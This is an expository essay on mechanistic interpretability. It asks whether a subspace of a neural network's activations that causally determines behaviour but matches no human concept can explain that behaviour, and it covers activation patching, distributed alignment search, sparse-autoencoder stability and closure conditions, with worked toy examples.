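# Causally autonomous but unlabelled components as explanations of neural network behaviour

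## What it means for a component to be causally sufficient but without a known meaning

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the numerical weights that determine what each layer computes, and nobody writes down what each part is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts do by examining the numbers inside a network, altering them, and seeing how its behaviour changes.

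Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most of this research looks for parts that match something people already have a word for. Sometimes researchers instead find a small part of the network's activity that determines how the network behaves on some task, whatever the rest of the network is doing, but that matches no concept anyone can name. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether finding such a part explains the behaviour.

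### Activation states and subspaces

When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer holds a number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation state. A layer of three units has three numbers, which can locate a point in a room by its distance from two adjoining walls and its height above the floor. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but each input still corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

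A direction is a line of travel through that space, either along a wall or at a slant. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, such as all the directions in which a person can walk across the floor of the room. Projecting a state onto a subspace keeps a few numbers and discards the rest. Similarly, when a lamp shines from directly above a hanging object, the shadow shows the object's position over the floor but not its height. The part that the projection discards, here the height, is the complement.

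Single units are usually poor candidates for meaningful parts because one unit often responds strongly to several things that people see as unrelated. Barez and colleagues, like most of the field, call this polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for directions that combine many units.

Suppose two units have values 3 and 1 on one input, and 2 and 2 on another. Projecting onto the direction that adds the units keeps their sum, which is 4 for both inputs. The complement keeps their difference, which is 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. If later layers use only the sum, the network treats the two inputs alike, even though each unit's value differs between them. Someone who inspected the units one at a time could easily miss this.

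### Swapping part of a state

To learn whether the sum matters, a researcher has to change it and leave the difference alone. The standard tool is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which runs the network on one input while replacing part of its state with the values that part takes on another input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the first the base input and the second the source input. In the example, suppose the base input produces the state 3 and 1, and the source input produces 5 and 5. Swapping in the source's sum, 10, while keeping the base's difference, 2, gives a state of 6 and 4. If the network, continuing from this state, gives the same answer as it does for the source input, then changing the sum was enough to change the answer.

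The cruder version, whole-state patching, replaces the entire state at one site, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a subspace. *PatchLens* (2026), which tries to explain the technique to non-experts, uses a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the state at one layer and one word position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that state carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and if the answer doesn't shift, the information was somewhere else.

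Swaps can also test an exact prediction. In a hypothetical example from an introduction by the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores the result in one particular place before adding the third. If so, the network should store 4 and answer 9 when given 1, 3 and 5, and store 9 and answer 15 when given 4, 5 and 6. Replacing the stored 4 in the first run with the stored 9 from the second should then produce 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input gives without the swap. An answer of 14 would be one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. Systematic agreement of this kind between a network and a simpler causal model is called causal abstraction.

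### Carrying information, making a difference, screening off

A component can carry information that the network doesn't use. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small separate model trained to read some quantity off the activation state. If the probe succeeds, the quantity can be read from the activations, but later layers may not use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the intended quantity in the training examples.

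*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) describes mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode from a component and how that component affects the output. The network studied counts black shapes in simple images, dividing each image into patches and holding a separate activation state for each patch. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from a patch containing a shape, yet replacing that patch's state with one from a two-shape image changed the answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the same patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping a patch's state for one from another image no longer changed the answer. These results come from one trained network and artificial images, so they cannot show how common such mismatches are, but they do show that neither decodability nor causal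 effect can be inferred from the other.

Showing that a component affects a behaviour is a stronger finding than showing that it carries information, but it is still far from showing that the component determines the behaviour. In their longer trials, Huang and Chang took an image with three shapes, erased two, and carried the surviving shape's state over from the original image. In certain middle layers, this raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. The transplanted state therefore affected the answer, but the answer also depended on something outside that state.

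Subspaces can fall short in the same way. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines a network that feeds its state back into itself at each step and has to track a location and decide when to stop. Manipulating the few directions along which the state varies most changed the network's stopping behaviour in predictable ways. When the experimenters held the remaining directions fixed, the leading four were still enough to track location, but performance suffered, so the other directions also contributed.

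Removing a component gives a different kind of evidence from swapping it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a network with a state of 256 numbers that receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at once and must report whichever one a signal indicates. Deleting a "motion" subspace cut accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour. This is good evidence that the motion task depends on the subspace, but it doesn't show whether the task also depends on something else.

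Removal can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a component's influence. If a network stores the same information in several places, swapping any one copy may change the answer, while deleting any one copy changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this pattern in an idealised model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares such arrangements to an OR-gate, which turns on when either of its two inputs is on. Each copy is sufficient only in the loose sense that swapping it can change the answer, since a researcher who holds one copy fixed can still change the answer through another.

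A subspace screens off its complement from a behaviour when, with the values in the subspace fixed, changing the complement doesn't affect that behaviour. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term for a relation between probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates with a barometer. A fall in air pressure makes the mercury drop and also brings a storm, so the mercury is a good predictor of the storm, but it adds no information for someone who already knows the pressure. In a network, researchers can set the values of both parts as well as observe them, though a strict test has to specify which changes to the complement count and how much change in the output is tolerable.

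A variable that screens off others still has causes of its own. In the encyclopedia's second example, once people have a virus, how they caught it makes no difference to whether they develop the disease, but something still infected each of them. Similarly, the input and earlier layers produce the values of a subspace in the middle of a network, and those values produce the answer.

An autonomous subspace screens off its complement, and its later values depend only on its own earlier values and the inputs. The second condition matters when a researcher follows a subspace through several layers or steps, because a subspace could determine the network's current answer even though its own next value depends on activity outside it. Physicists use the word similarly. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) treats large-scale variables as autonomous when the equations for how they change need no microscopic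 detail. The temperature of a gas can be autonomous in this sense and still rise when a burner heats the gas. Likewise, an autonomous subspace is independent of the rest of the network's state, but a new input will change it as readily as any other part of the network.

### Labels, and what it is to lack one

None of these findings shows what a component represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that has the causal effect, such as a direction in activation space, and it is what swaps and deletions act on. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, such as positive sentiment in a film review. A label describes this content in human concepts.

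Some labels fit better than others. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say the name is not a bad first guess but warn that it can lead people to assume the unit matches their own concept of sentiment. They would rather give the unit a new word, to remind people that the match is probably partial and that the mismatches still need to be studied.

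A component lacks a label when no available description is adequate. This may be because nobody has looked hard enough, because every candidate description fits most inputs but fails on the rest, or because the only accurate description runs to pages. The network may also sort its inputs in a way that matches no human category, in which case some philosophers speak of an alien concept. These cases look the same to an observer, at least at first.

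A component is opaque when researchers know its causal effects but have found no adequate label for it. The field's vocabulary fits such components poorly. Barez and colleagues accept that a concept inside a network may have no natural human description, but they reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. By that usage, an opaque component is not a feature, even if it controls much of the network's behaviour.

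Researchers can know a good deal about the causal behaviour of a component that is opaque in this sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which any successful intervention shows, from causal role, the component's particular job in the computation. A researcher can learn this role, meaning what sets the component's value and what that value changes, without knowing what the component represents. As Geiger and colleagues remark, there is an obvious sense in which people already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since its weights and arithmetic are open to inspection. Yet few people would say that this knowledge amounts to understanding the network.

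### The behaviour being explained

A claim that a component is sufficient must also specify the behaviour and the inputs it covers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a swap reveals only what handles the difference between the two prompts, and that the result does not extend beyond the range of prompts tested. In the Eiffel Tower example, the answer to both prompts is a city, so a successful swap may show where the model keeps track of which city, but not why it answers with a city at all. The same component can also be sufficient for one task and not for another. A subspace might screen off everything else when the model answers questions about landmarks, but be one influence among many when it translates a poem.

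### A plain case

Suppose a bank uses a network that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse". At one layer, the activation state has 4,096 numbers. A researcher finds a two-dimensional subspace of that layer and tests it on several thousand ordinary applications. When she swaps the two coordinates in this subspace between a pair of applications, their answers swap too. The answers don't change if she instead swaps the rest of the layer's activation state. She can plot every application as a point on a graph of the two coordinates and draw the line that divides the approvals from the refusals.

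Then she tries to say what the two numbers represent. Income and debt each fit roughly, but each fails on hundreds of applications, as does every combination she can put into words. Applications that sit side by side on her sheet have nothing in common that she or the bank's loan officers can name. When an applicant asks why the network refused him, she can point to his dot, but it is unclear whether that explains the refusal.

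One answer is that she has not explained the refusal, because an explanation has to be in terms people can understand, and two numbers with no known meaning do not provide that. On this view, she has found which numbers produce the refusal but still has to work out what they represent.

The other answer is that she has explained the network's answer, for the range of applications she tested, because she knows what determines it and what would have changed it. A label would make the explanation easier to remember and share, but the explanation does not need one.

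## Finding a candidate subspace

In the bank example, the researcher found a subspace first and then failed to name it. In most searches, a researcher instead starts by guessing what the network represents, such as an applicant's income, and then looks for a part of the state that behaves as income would. Anything she finds this way already has a label, so she will usually find an opaque component only if she searches without deciding in advance what it should mean.

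### Starting from a hypothesis

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether such searches have a unique answer, calls the usual order "what-then-where". The standard method of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The network that adds three numbers can illustrate how DAS works.

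The researcher first writes down a simpler causal model with an intermediate variable, here S, the sum of the first two numbers. She then prepares many pairs of base and source inputs, each with the answer this model predicts after S is swapped, such as the 14 in the earlier example.

Now she has to make the matching swap inside the network, but she doesn't know where S is, and it may lie across many units. So she multiplies the activation state by a rotation matrix R, which turns the axes of the space without stretching it or losing any information. In the earlier example with two units, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to the sum of the units and another proportional to their difference. She swaps a block of the new coordinates, say the first k, and rotates back. If b is the base state and s the source state, the network continues from

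b′ = Rᵀ(D R s + (I − D) R b)

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, I leaves every coordinate as it is, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. With k = 1 and the states from before, 3 and 1 for the base and 5 and 5 for the source, the formula gives 6 and 4, the same result as swapping the sum by hand.

R starts out arbitrary, and most answers after a swap are wrong. The researcher then trains R by gradient descent to bring the answers closer to the predicted ones, keeping the network's own weights fixed. After training, the k coordinates define the candidate subspace.

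She then tries the swap on new pairs and reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the simpler model predicts. A score of 1 for every variable would mean that intervening on the network always had the same effect as the matching intervention on the simpler model.

If the simpler model has several variables, each gets its own block. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with an extra block for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. Restricting the alignment map to a rotation matters because a flexible enough non-linear map can make almost any hypothesis fit.

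In plain DAS, the researcher has to try several values of k to find the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask trained along with the rotation. The mask gives each coordinate a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that coordinate comes from the source. The paper applies this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, and finds that a causal model with two yes-or-no variables describes how Alpaca solves a simple numerical problem.

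### The label can be wrong

DAS trains on the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so every subspace it returns comes with a label. A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

The paper that introduced DAS reports perfect alignments in two experiments. One was for a variable that records whether two things are equal, and the other was for lexical entailment, the relation in which one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". The researchers could break the entailment subspace down into smaller parts that represented the identity of the words, but the equality subspace did not break down in this way.

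Both alignments had perfect IIA, so that score alone could not distinguish them. A subspace that stores the identities of two words can have the same effect in these swaps as one that stores entailment, because the identities determine whether the entailment holds. "Entailment" therefore correctly described the subspace's effect in the experiment but was a poor description of its contents. Someone relying only on the score would have concluded that the network represented an abstract relation at a point where it still represented particular words.

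A low score is also hard to interpret. The network may not use the variable at all, it may use it at another layer, or the training may have settled on a bad rotation. The researcher does not learn what the network uses instead in any of these cases. A high score can also mislead, because a search that trains on the network's answers can find a subspace that changes those answers by a route the network does not normally take.

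### Dividing the space without a hypothesis

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, guess how networks store information without specifying what they store. Some facts about an input are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a", and the subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob. Other facts can combine freely, such as the previous word and the topic of the text. Huang and Hahn expect a network to store each set of mutually exclusive values in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

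If so, the subspaces should tell an observer little about one another. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero when the two are independent. For many subspaces at once, the corresponding measure is the total correlation,

C = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. Rotating the state doesn't change the last term, the entropy of the whole. So a rotation that makes each subspace more predictable by itself also makes the subspaces more independent.

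Huang and Hahn estimate entropy from the distances between states. They rotate the state, cut the new coordinates into blocks, and measure how far each state lies from its nearest neighbour within each block. They then adjust the rotation to shrink these distances. Points in a block that holds a single set of mutually exclusive values gather along a few lines and have close neighbours, while points in a block that mixes two sets spread over all the combinations and lie further apart. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose state has 768 numbers, they start with blocks of 32 coordinates and merge any pair whose mutual information stays above a threshold. The procedure uses only activation states, not the network's answers.

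Huang and Hahn found 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers they studied. To test whether these mattered to the network, they used interchange interventions on tasks whose workings other researchers had already mapped. One task begins "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any number above 32 is a valid continuation. They replaced the state in one subspace at a time with the state from a version of the sentence with 1701. Replacing it in one 64-dimensional subspace cut the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points, while no other subspace cut it by more than 5.4.

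Effects were not always so concentrated. Huang and Hahn measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five other ways of dividing the space. The basic score on one test was only 0.50, below the 0.6 they regard as satisfactory.

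Huang and Hahn also tried the method on two larger language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave the models false statements, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for his field. Qwen repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. They then replaced its activations in one subspace, covering 256 of 1,536 dimensions, with those from a run that used an invented name instead of Planck's. After this swap, Qwen always repeated the false statement, as if it could no longer draw on its own knowledge of Planck. Swapping the same subspace from a run with an invented name only in the false statement had no such effect.

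Huang and Hahn tried to name the subspaces only after finding them. They stored more than a million states, picked one, and retrieved the others that pointed in a similar direction within a given subspace. Then they read the texts that had produced these states and looked for what the texts had in common. They found 11 subspaces at layer 4 of GPT-2. One held the previous word, another the position in the text, and another the topic. Two of the 11 had no clear interpretation, and neither did four of the 13 at layer 9.

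One such leftover, a 32-dimensional subspace at layer 8, mattered for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. When Huang and Hahn swapped in states from sentences with the first two names reversed, this subspace had the largest effect, 2.31 on their scale against 0.78 for the next. Nearly all of its states point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in length, and Huang and Hahn could not say with confidence what the length represents. In sentences of this kind it encodes the position of the repeated name, but they suspect that this is part of something more general, perhaps a signal to ignore part of the text.

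This subspace is close to an opaque component, because it has a strong known effect and a label that fits only one kind of sentence. But it doesn't screen off its complement, since swapping other subspaces also changed the answer. Huang and Hahn leave open why it is hard to interpret. Further training might have separated it more cleanly, meaningful subspaces may not be orthogonal, or the network may use a variable that people cannot easily describe by looking at its inputs.

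### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for mechanisms in a network's weights, because the weights stay the same while activations change with every input. They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and try to write that list as a sum of simpler lists, which they call parameter components. Their hypothetical example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single component, possibly spread over several layers. Deleting that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

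Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components towards three goals:

- The components should add up to the original weights.
- A few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes, keeps only the largest contributors, and trains these to give the original output.
- Each component in use should be simple, which means that it involves as few directions in activation space, across as few layers, as possible.

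The last goal connects this approach to subspaces, because a simple component reads from and writes to only a small part of the state. Together, the three goals amount to a search for the shortest accurate description of what the network does on each input, rather than a full list of every unit's behaviour.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had units, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with a small error. The components were easy to name because the experimenters knew what each mechanism was for, so the results give little evidence about how often components in a real language model would lack a label. Braun and colleagues list the amount of computation the method needs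 and its sensitivity to training settings among the obstacles to using it on larger models. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which eases both problems, and applied it to slightly larger models.

### Features that change and subspaces that stay

The sparse autoencoder is the most widely used method of searching without a hypothesis. It is a second network that rewrites each activation state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature, whether or not anyone can interpret it, and then try to label the features one by one.

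That only makes sense if the features belong to the network under study. If they depend on accidents of the autoencoder's training, their labels describe those accidents instead of the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data. The autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights, and each had a dictionary of 16,384 features. The researchers checked which of one autoencoder's features reappeared in the other 95, counting two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

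About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%. The proportions varied a good deal between models and layers. In one layer of Gemma-2 2B, only 0.5% of the features were unstable, while in one setting of Pythia-160M, 47% were.

As a group, though, the unstable features occupied a more limited part of the space than the stable ones, and this part was very similar from one run to another. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify one run's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on another run's features. They suggest that each autoencoder finds the same region but uses different axes to describe it.

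To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in varied directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the runs agreed on the plane much more than expected by chance. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features but, as they acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

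For the unstable tenth, the region is a better candidate for a label than any single feature, because a different starting point would have produced different features. Hu and colleagues cite the result to support a general rule that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. But the region's effective dimension was roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65%, compared with about 80% for the stable features). That is too large to label as one thing, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier is stronger evidence than the overlap. Deleting the unstable features also damaged the network's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features.

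As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the features were stable, but many of the descriptions a language model wrote for them still scored well at predicting where the features would be active. A label attached after the search can therefore fit a feature's activity even when the feature is an artefact of one training run.

### Low-dimensional activity in brains and recurrent networks

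Neuroscientists moved from studying single cells to studying subspaces earlier. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review evidence that cells with a clear preference for one kind of stimulus are relatively uncommon, and that information about stimuli and behaviour often lies in a few dimensions of the joint activity of many cells. They also describe other researchers' finding, similar to the one from autoencoders, that networks trained on the same task from different random starts had units that spanned overlapping subspaces, even though the individual units differed.

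A low-dimensional pattern in recordings might only reflect which cells happen to be active together. Barrett and colleagues answer this worry with an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in which animals controlled a device through electrodes in the brain. The experimenters changed how the device translated brain activity into movement. The animals could adapt when the new translation required patterns within the existing low-dimensional space but not when it required patterns outside that space, so the space limited what they could learn.

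The best-known use of such a space to explain a behaviour is in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013). Monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the motion or the colour. The network of 256 numbers from the discussion of deletion performs a version of this task. Recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex showed that evidence about the irrelevant property still reached it, so the brain was not simply blocking that evidence earlier.

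Mante and colleagues wanted to work out how a circuit could ignore evidence it receives, so they trained a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, on the same task. They then looked for states at which the network stops changing, using a technique that Sussillo and Barak set out in a separate paper that year. In each context these states lay along a line, and the network's position on the line recorded the evidence so far. Each new piece of evidence pushed the state off the line. The state then settled back onto it, either further along or where it had started, depending on how the push lined up with a direction they called the selection vector. The cue changed this direction, so colour evidence moved the state along the line in one context but had no lasting effect in the other.

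Mante and colleagues used a hypothesis-first method to find directions for motion, colour and choice. They fitted the activity to quantities they had chosen themselves, so these directions had labels from the start. The selection vector is instead named for what it does, and the explanation doesn't require it to represent anything in the world. It is therefore a precedent for explaining a behaviour by a component's causal role without saying what the component represents. The full analysis applies only to the artificial network. The similarity between the network's activity and the recordings from monkeys makes the mechanism plausible in monkeys, but nobody tested it by changing the selection vector in a brain.

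### Choosing a route

A hypothesis is the better starting point for studying a particular behaviour. Because DAS trains on the behaviour itself, it can locate a subspace of one or two dimensions. The partition of GPT-2 could not have isolated a subspace of fewer than 32 dimensions, so it would have put the loan researcher's two coordinates inside a larger block. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that quantities with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably occupy subspaces too small for their current method. A hypothesis also makes a prediction that can turn out to be false, whereas partitioning always returns some set of subspaces.

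Searching without a hypothesis makes sense when the researcher suspects that the network uses something nobody has thought of. Researchers found the layer 8 subspace in GPT-2 this way, and they might never have found it by testing a list of plausible variables. But the search still depends on an assumption about how networks are organised. Huang and Hahn assume independent subspaces, Braun and colleagues assume short descriptions, and researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that a few directions are enough for each input. If the assumption is false for a network, the method will still divide the network up, but the pieces may mean nothing because the division is wrong.

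The researcher at the bank could also combine the two approaches. She could run DAS with only the hypothesis that some subspace determines the network's answer, without assuming that the subspace represents income, debt or anything else in particular. She would train the rotation so that each swap makes the network give the source application's answer.

She would have to choose the layer carefully. Near the end of the network, the search will probably find where the network has already stored its decision, and "approve or refuse" is a good label for that. At an earlier layer, the subspace might hold whatever the decision depends on, which she wants to understand but may be unable to name.

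## Testing whether the subspace screens off the rest of the network

If the search at the bank succeeds, the researcher has two coordinates that change the network's answer when she swaps them. But she has learned little about the rest of the layer, the complement. It might still affect the answer, or it might affect the two coordinates at a later stage. She needs a separate test for each possibility.

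### Output screening and closure

The activation state is x, and its projection onto the subspace is z = Lx, where the matrix L has one row for each coordinate of z.

Output screening is the form of screening off in which the network's output is a function of z alone, written output = g(z). The philosopher James Woodward calls the general relation conditional irrelevance.

The other condition for an autonomous subspace is closure, which means that the next value of z, written z′, depends only on the current value and any inputs u that arrive in between, so z′ = h(z, u) for some function h. "Next" refers to the next time step in a recurrent network and the next layer in a layered one, where the researcher has to choose a projection for that layer too.

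Output screening can hold without closure. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) studies when a change to an input, such as rotating the colours of an image, has a matching operation on a network's internal features. One of Sun's examples applies directly here. A state consists of two numbers, the projection keeps the first, and the task uses only the first, so output screening is perfect. But if the next step swaps the two numbers, closure fails because the new first number is the old second number, which the projection discarded.

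Closure can also hold without output screening. A counter that goes up by one at every step is closed whatever the rest of the network does, but the network's output may not depend on the counter.

The online essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* suggests a quick check related to output screening. Its example is a layer that turns 512 numbers into 512 others through a summary of only 22. To detect such a summary, a researcher computes the layer's Jacobian at many different states. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If the summary exists, at most 22 independent directions of input change will affect the output at any state.

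For a fixed subspace, the directions that affect the output also have to be the same at every state. If the output is x₁² + x₂², only one direction affects it at any given state, but that direction points away from the origin and so differs from state to state. No single fixed direction determines the output, even though it depends only on the distance from the origin. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes, and a swap between two loan applications may be a large change.

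### A network of three units

In a linear network with no further inputs, the next state is x′ = Ax for some matrix A, and closure holds exactly when LA = ML for some matrix M. If such an M exists, then z′ = LAx = MLx = Mz, so z′ depends only on z. If no such M exists, some change to the state changes z′ without changing z. Inputs added at each step don't affect this condition, because they add the same amount to z′ whatever the state of the complement.

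Take a network of three units with these rules:

x₁′ = 0.6x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.3x₃

x₂′ = 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ − 0.3x₃

x₃′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2x₃

Let the summary be z = x₁ + x₂ and the output be 2z. Output screening holds by construction. Adding the first two rules gives z′ = 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, because the two x₃ terms cancel. So z′ = 0.8z, and closure holds with M = 0.8.

The states (1, 2, 5) and (3, 0, −4) both have z = 3. They go to (2.3, 0.1, 2.4) and (0.6, 1.8, 0.4), which both have z = 2.4. The third unit affects each of the other two but not their sum.

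Now change the 0.3 in the first rule to 0.5. The x₃ terms no longer cancel, and z′ = 0.8z + 0.2x₃. The same two states now go to different values:

| State | z | z′ in the original network | z′ in the altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5) | 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| (3, 0, −4) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The output at any moment remains 2z, so output screening still holds. But knowing only that z = 3 is no longer enough to predict the output one step later, which could be 6.8 or 3.2.

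In both versions, z affects x₃, but this doesn't prevent closure. Sun divides a linear transformation into four parts, according to whether each part starts and ends in the retained numbers or the discarded ones. Only the part that carries information from the discarded numbers into the retained ones can prevent closure. A subspace can therefore be closed however strongly it influences its complement, provided the complement doesn't influence it.

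Every linear network of three units has at least one closed summary. The altered network still has one, roughly x₁ + 1.06x₂ + 0.25x₃, which shrinks to about 0.914 of its value at each step. But the output is not a function of this summary, so it wouldn't help explain what the network does.

### The same condition in other fields

Mathematicians have studied closure for decades under the name lumpability. A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Lumping the chain means sorting its states into groups and tracking only which group it is in. For the groups to form a Markov chain of their own, every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any other given group. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) start from this classical condition in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of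 Markov chains*.

Suppose each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and rain follows 20% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days. A forecaster who cares only about rain can then group sunny and cloudy days as "dry". If rain followed 10% of sunny days and 40% of cloudy ones, she would need to know which kind of dry day it was. In matrix form, the condition for grouping states this way is LA = ML with rows and columns exchanged, where L records which group each state belongs to. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) uses a version even closer to the three-unit network, which groups states whose coordinates have the same sum.

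A chain can have several lumpings that cut across one another. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup list ten for a chain of eight states. One pairs state 1 with state 2, another pairs it with state 3, and a third pairs it with state 4. So finding one closed summary doesn't show that it is the only one.

*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) applies a similar idea to flocks of birds, brains and other systems of many parts. A large-scale variable is dynamically independent if adding the history of the parts does not improve predictions of it made from its own history and the environment's. Their example is a galaxy, whose average position and total momentum can be predicted without information about individual stars. An arbitrary summary of the stars would almost certainly lack this property. In a neural network, the inputs correspond to the environment.

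They measure departures from independence with transfer entropy,

H(Yₜ | past of Y and E) − H(Yₜ | past of X and E)

where Y is the large-scale variable, X the parts, E the environment and H the uncertainty that remains. The measure is zero when the parts add nothing. For a linear system whose next state depends only on its present one, their condition for zero reduces to LA = ML.

Two things limit the use of this measure on trained networks. First, Barnett and Seth could search for independent summaries among at most about 100 variables, while one layer of GPT-2 Small has 768. Second, most networks are deterministic, but transfer entropy needs randomness and becomes infinite for deterministic systems with continuous values. Barnett and Seth suggest adding a little noise and studying what happens as the noise shrinks. A researcher who can edit the network's state can more simply change the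 complement and see whether z′ changes.

### Why observation alone misleads

Suppose the earlier layers of the altered network always set x₃ equal to x₁ + x₂. A researcher records thousands of these states and z′, the value of z that follows each one. Since x₃ equals z in all her data, z′ = 0.8z + 0.2x₃ equals z, and every point on her graph of z′ against z lies on a straight line.

She would wrongly conclude that the subspace is closed. She would also get the rule wrong, because in her data z appears to keep its value from step to step, when in fact z′ = 0.8z + 0.2x₃. More recordings of the same kind can't correct either mistake. But if she takes the state (1, 2, 3), which normally goes to z′ = 3, and sets x₃ to 0, z′ falls to 2.4, which shows that x₃ affects z′ from outside the subspace.

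A similar problem arises with lumpability. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) describes chains that are only weakly lumpable, meaning that the groups behave like a Markov chain from some starting distributions but perhaps not from others. Someone who observed the chain only from favourable starting distributions might never notice that the grouping fails for the rest.

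A summary can also pass a purely statistical test when it has nothing to do with the network's computation. *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out that noise can be dynamically independent without any causal structure. Pure noise is unpredictable, so information about the parts can't improve a prediction of it.

Observation can still answer the narrower question of whether states that arise naturally and agree on z go on to behave alike. Sun tests something similar with pairs of images that a later part of a vision network treats as nearly equal. If the network has an internal operation that matches a given transformation of the images, that later part should still treat the pair as nearly equal after both images are transformed. Across four networks, this held for between 25% and 46% of pairs after their colours were rotated, and between 58% and 82% after heat diffusion, which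 blurs an image. Chance would give 1%, so the condition holds approximately but far from exactly.

In the network where x₃ always equals z, a test of this kind would find no leak, because natural states that agree on z also agree on x₃. On natural inputs, z predicts z′ perfectly. But x₃ also causes z′, so the prediction would fail on an unusual input where x₃ differed from z.

### Choosing where to intervene

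The researcher has to decide what belongs to the complement before she changes anything. In a language model, each layer holds a separate state for every word position, and later layers combine information from different positions. So a subspace at one position could screen off the rest of that position's state while other positions still affected the answer.

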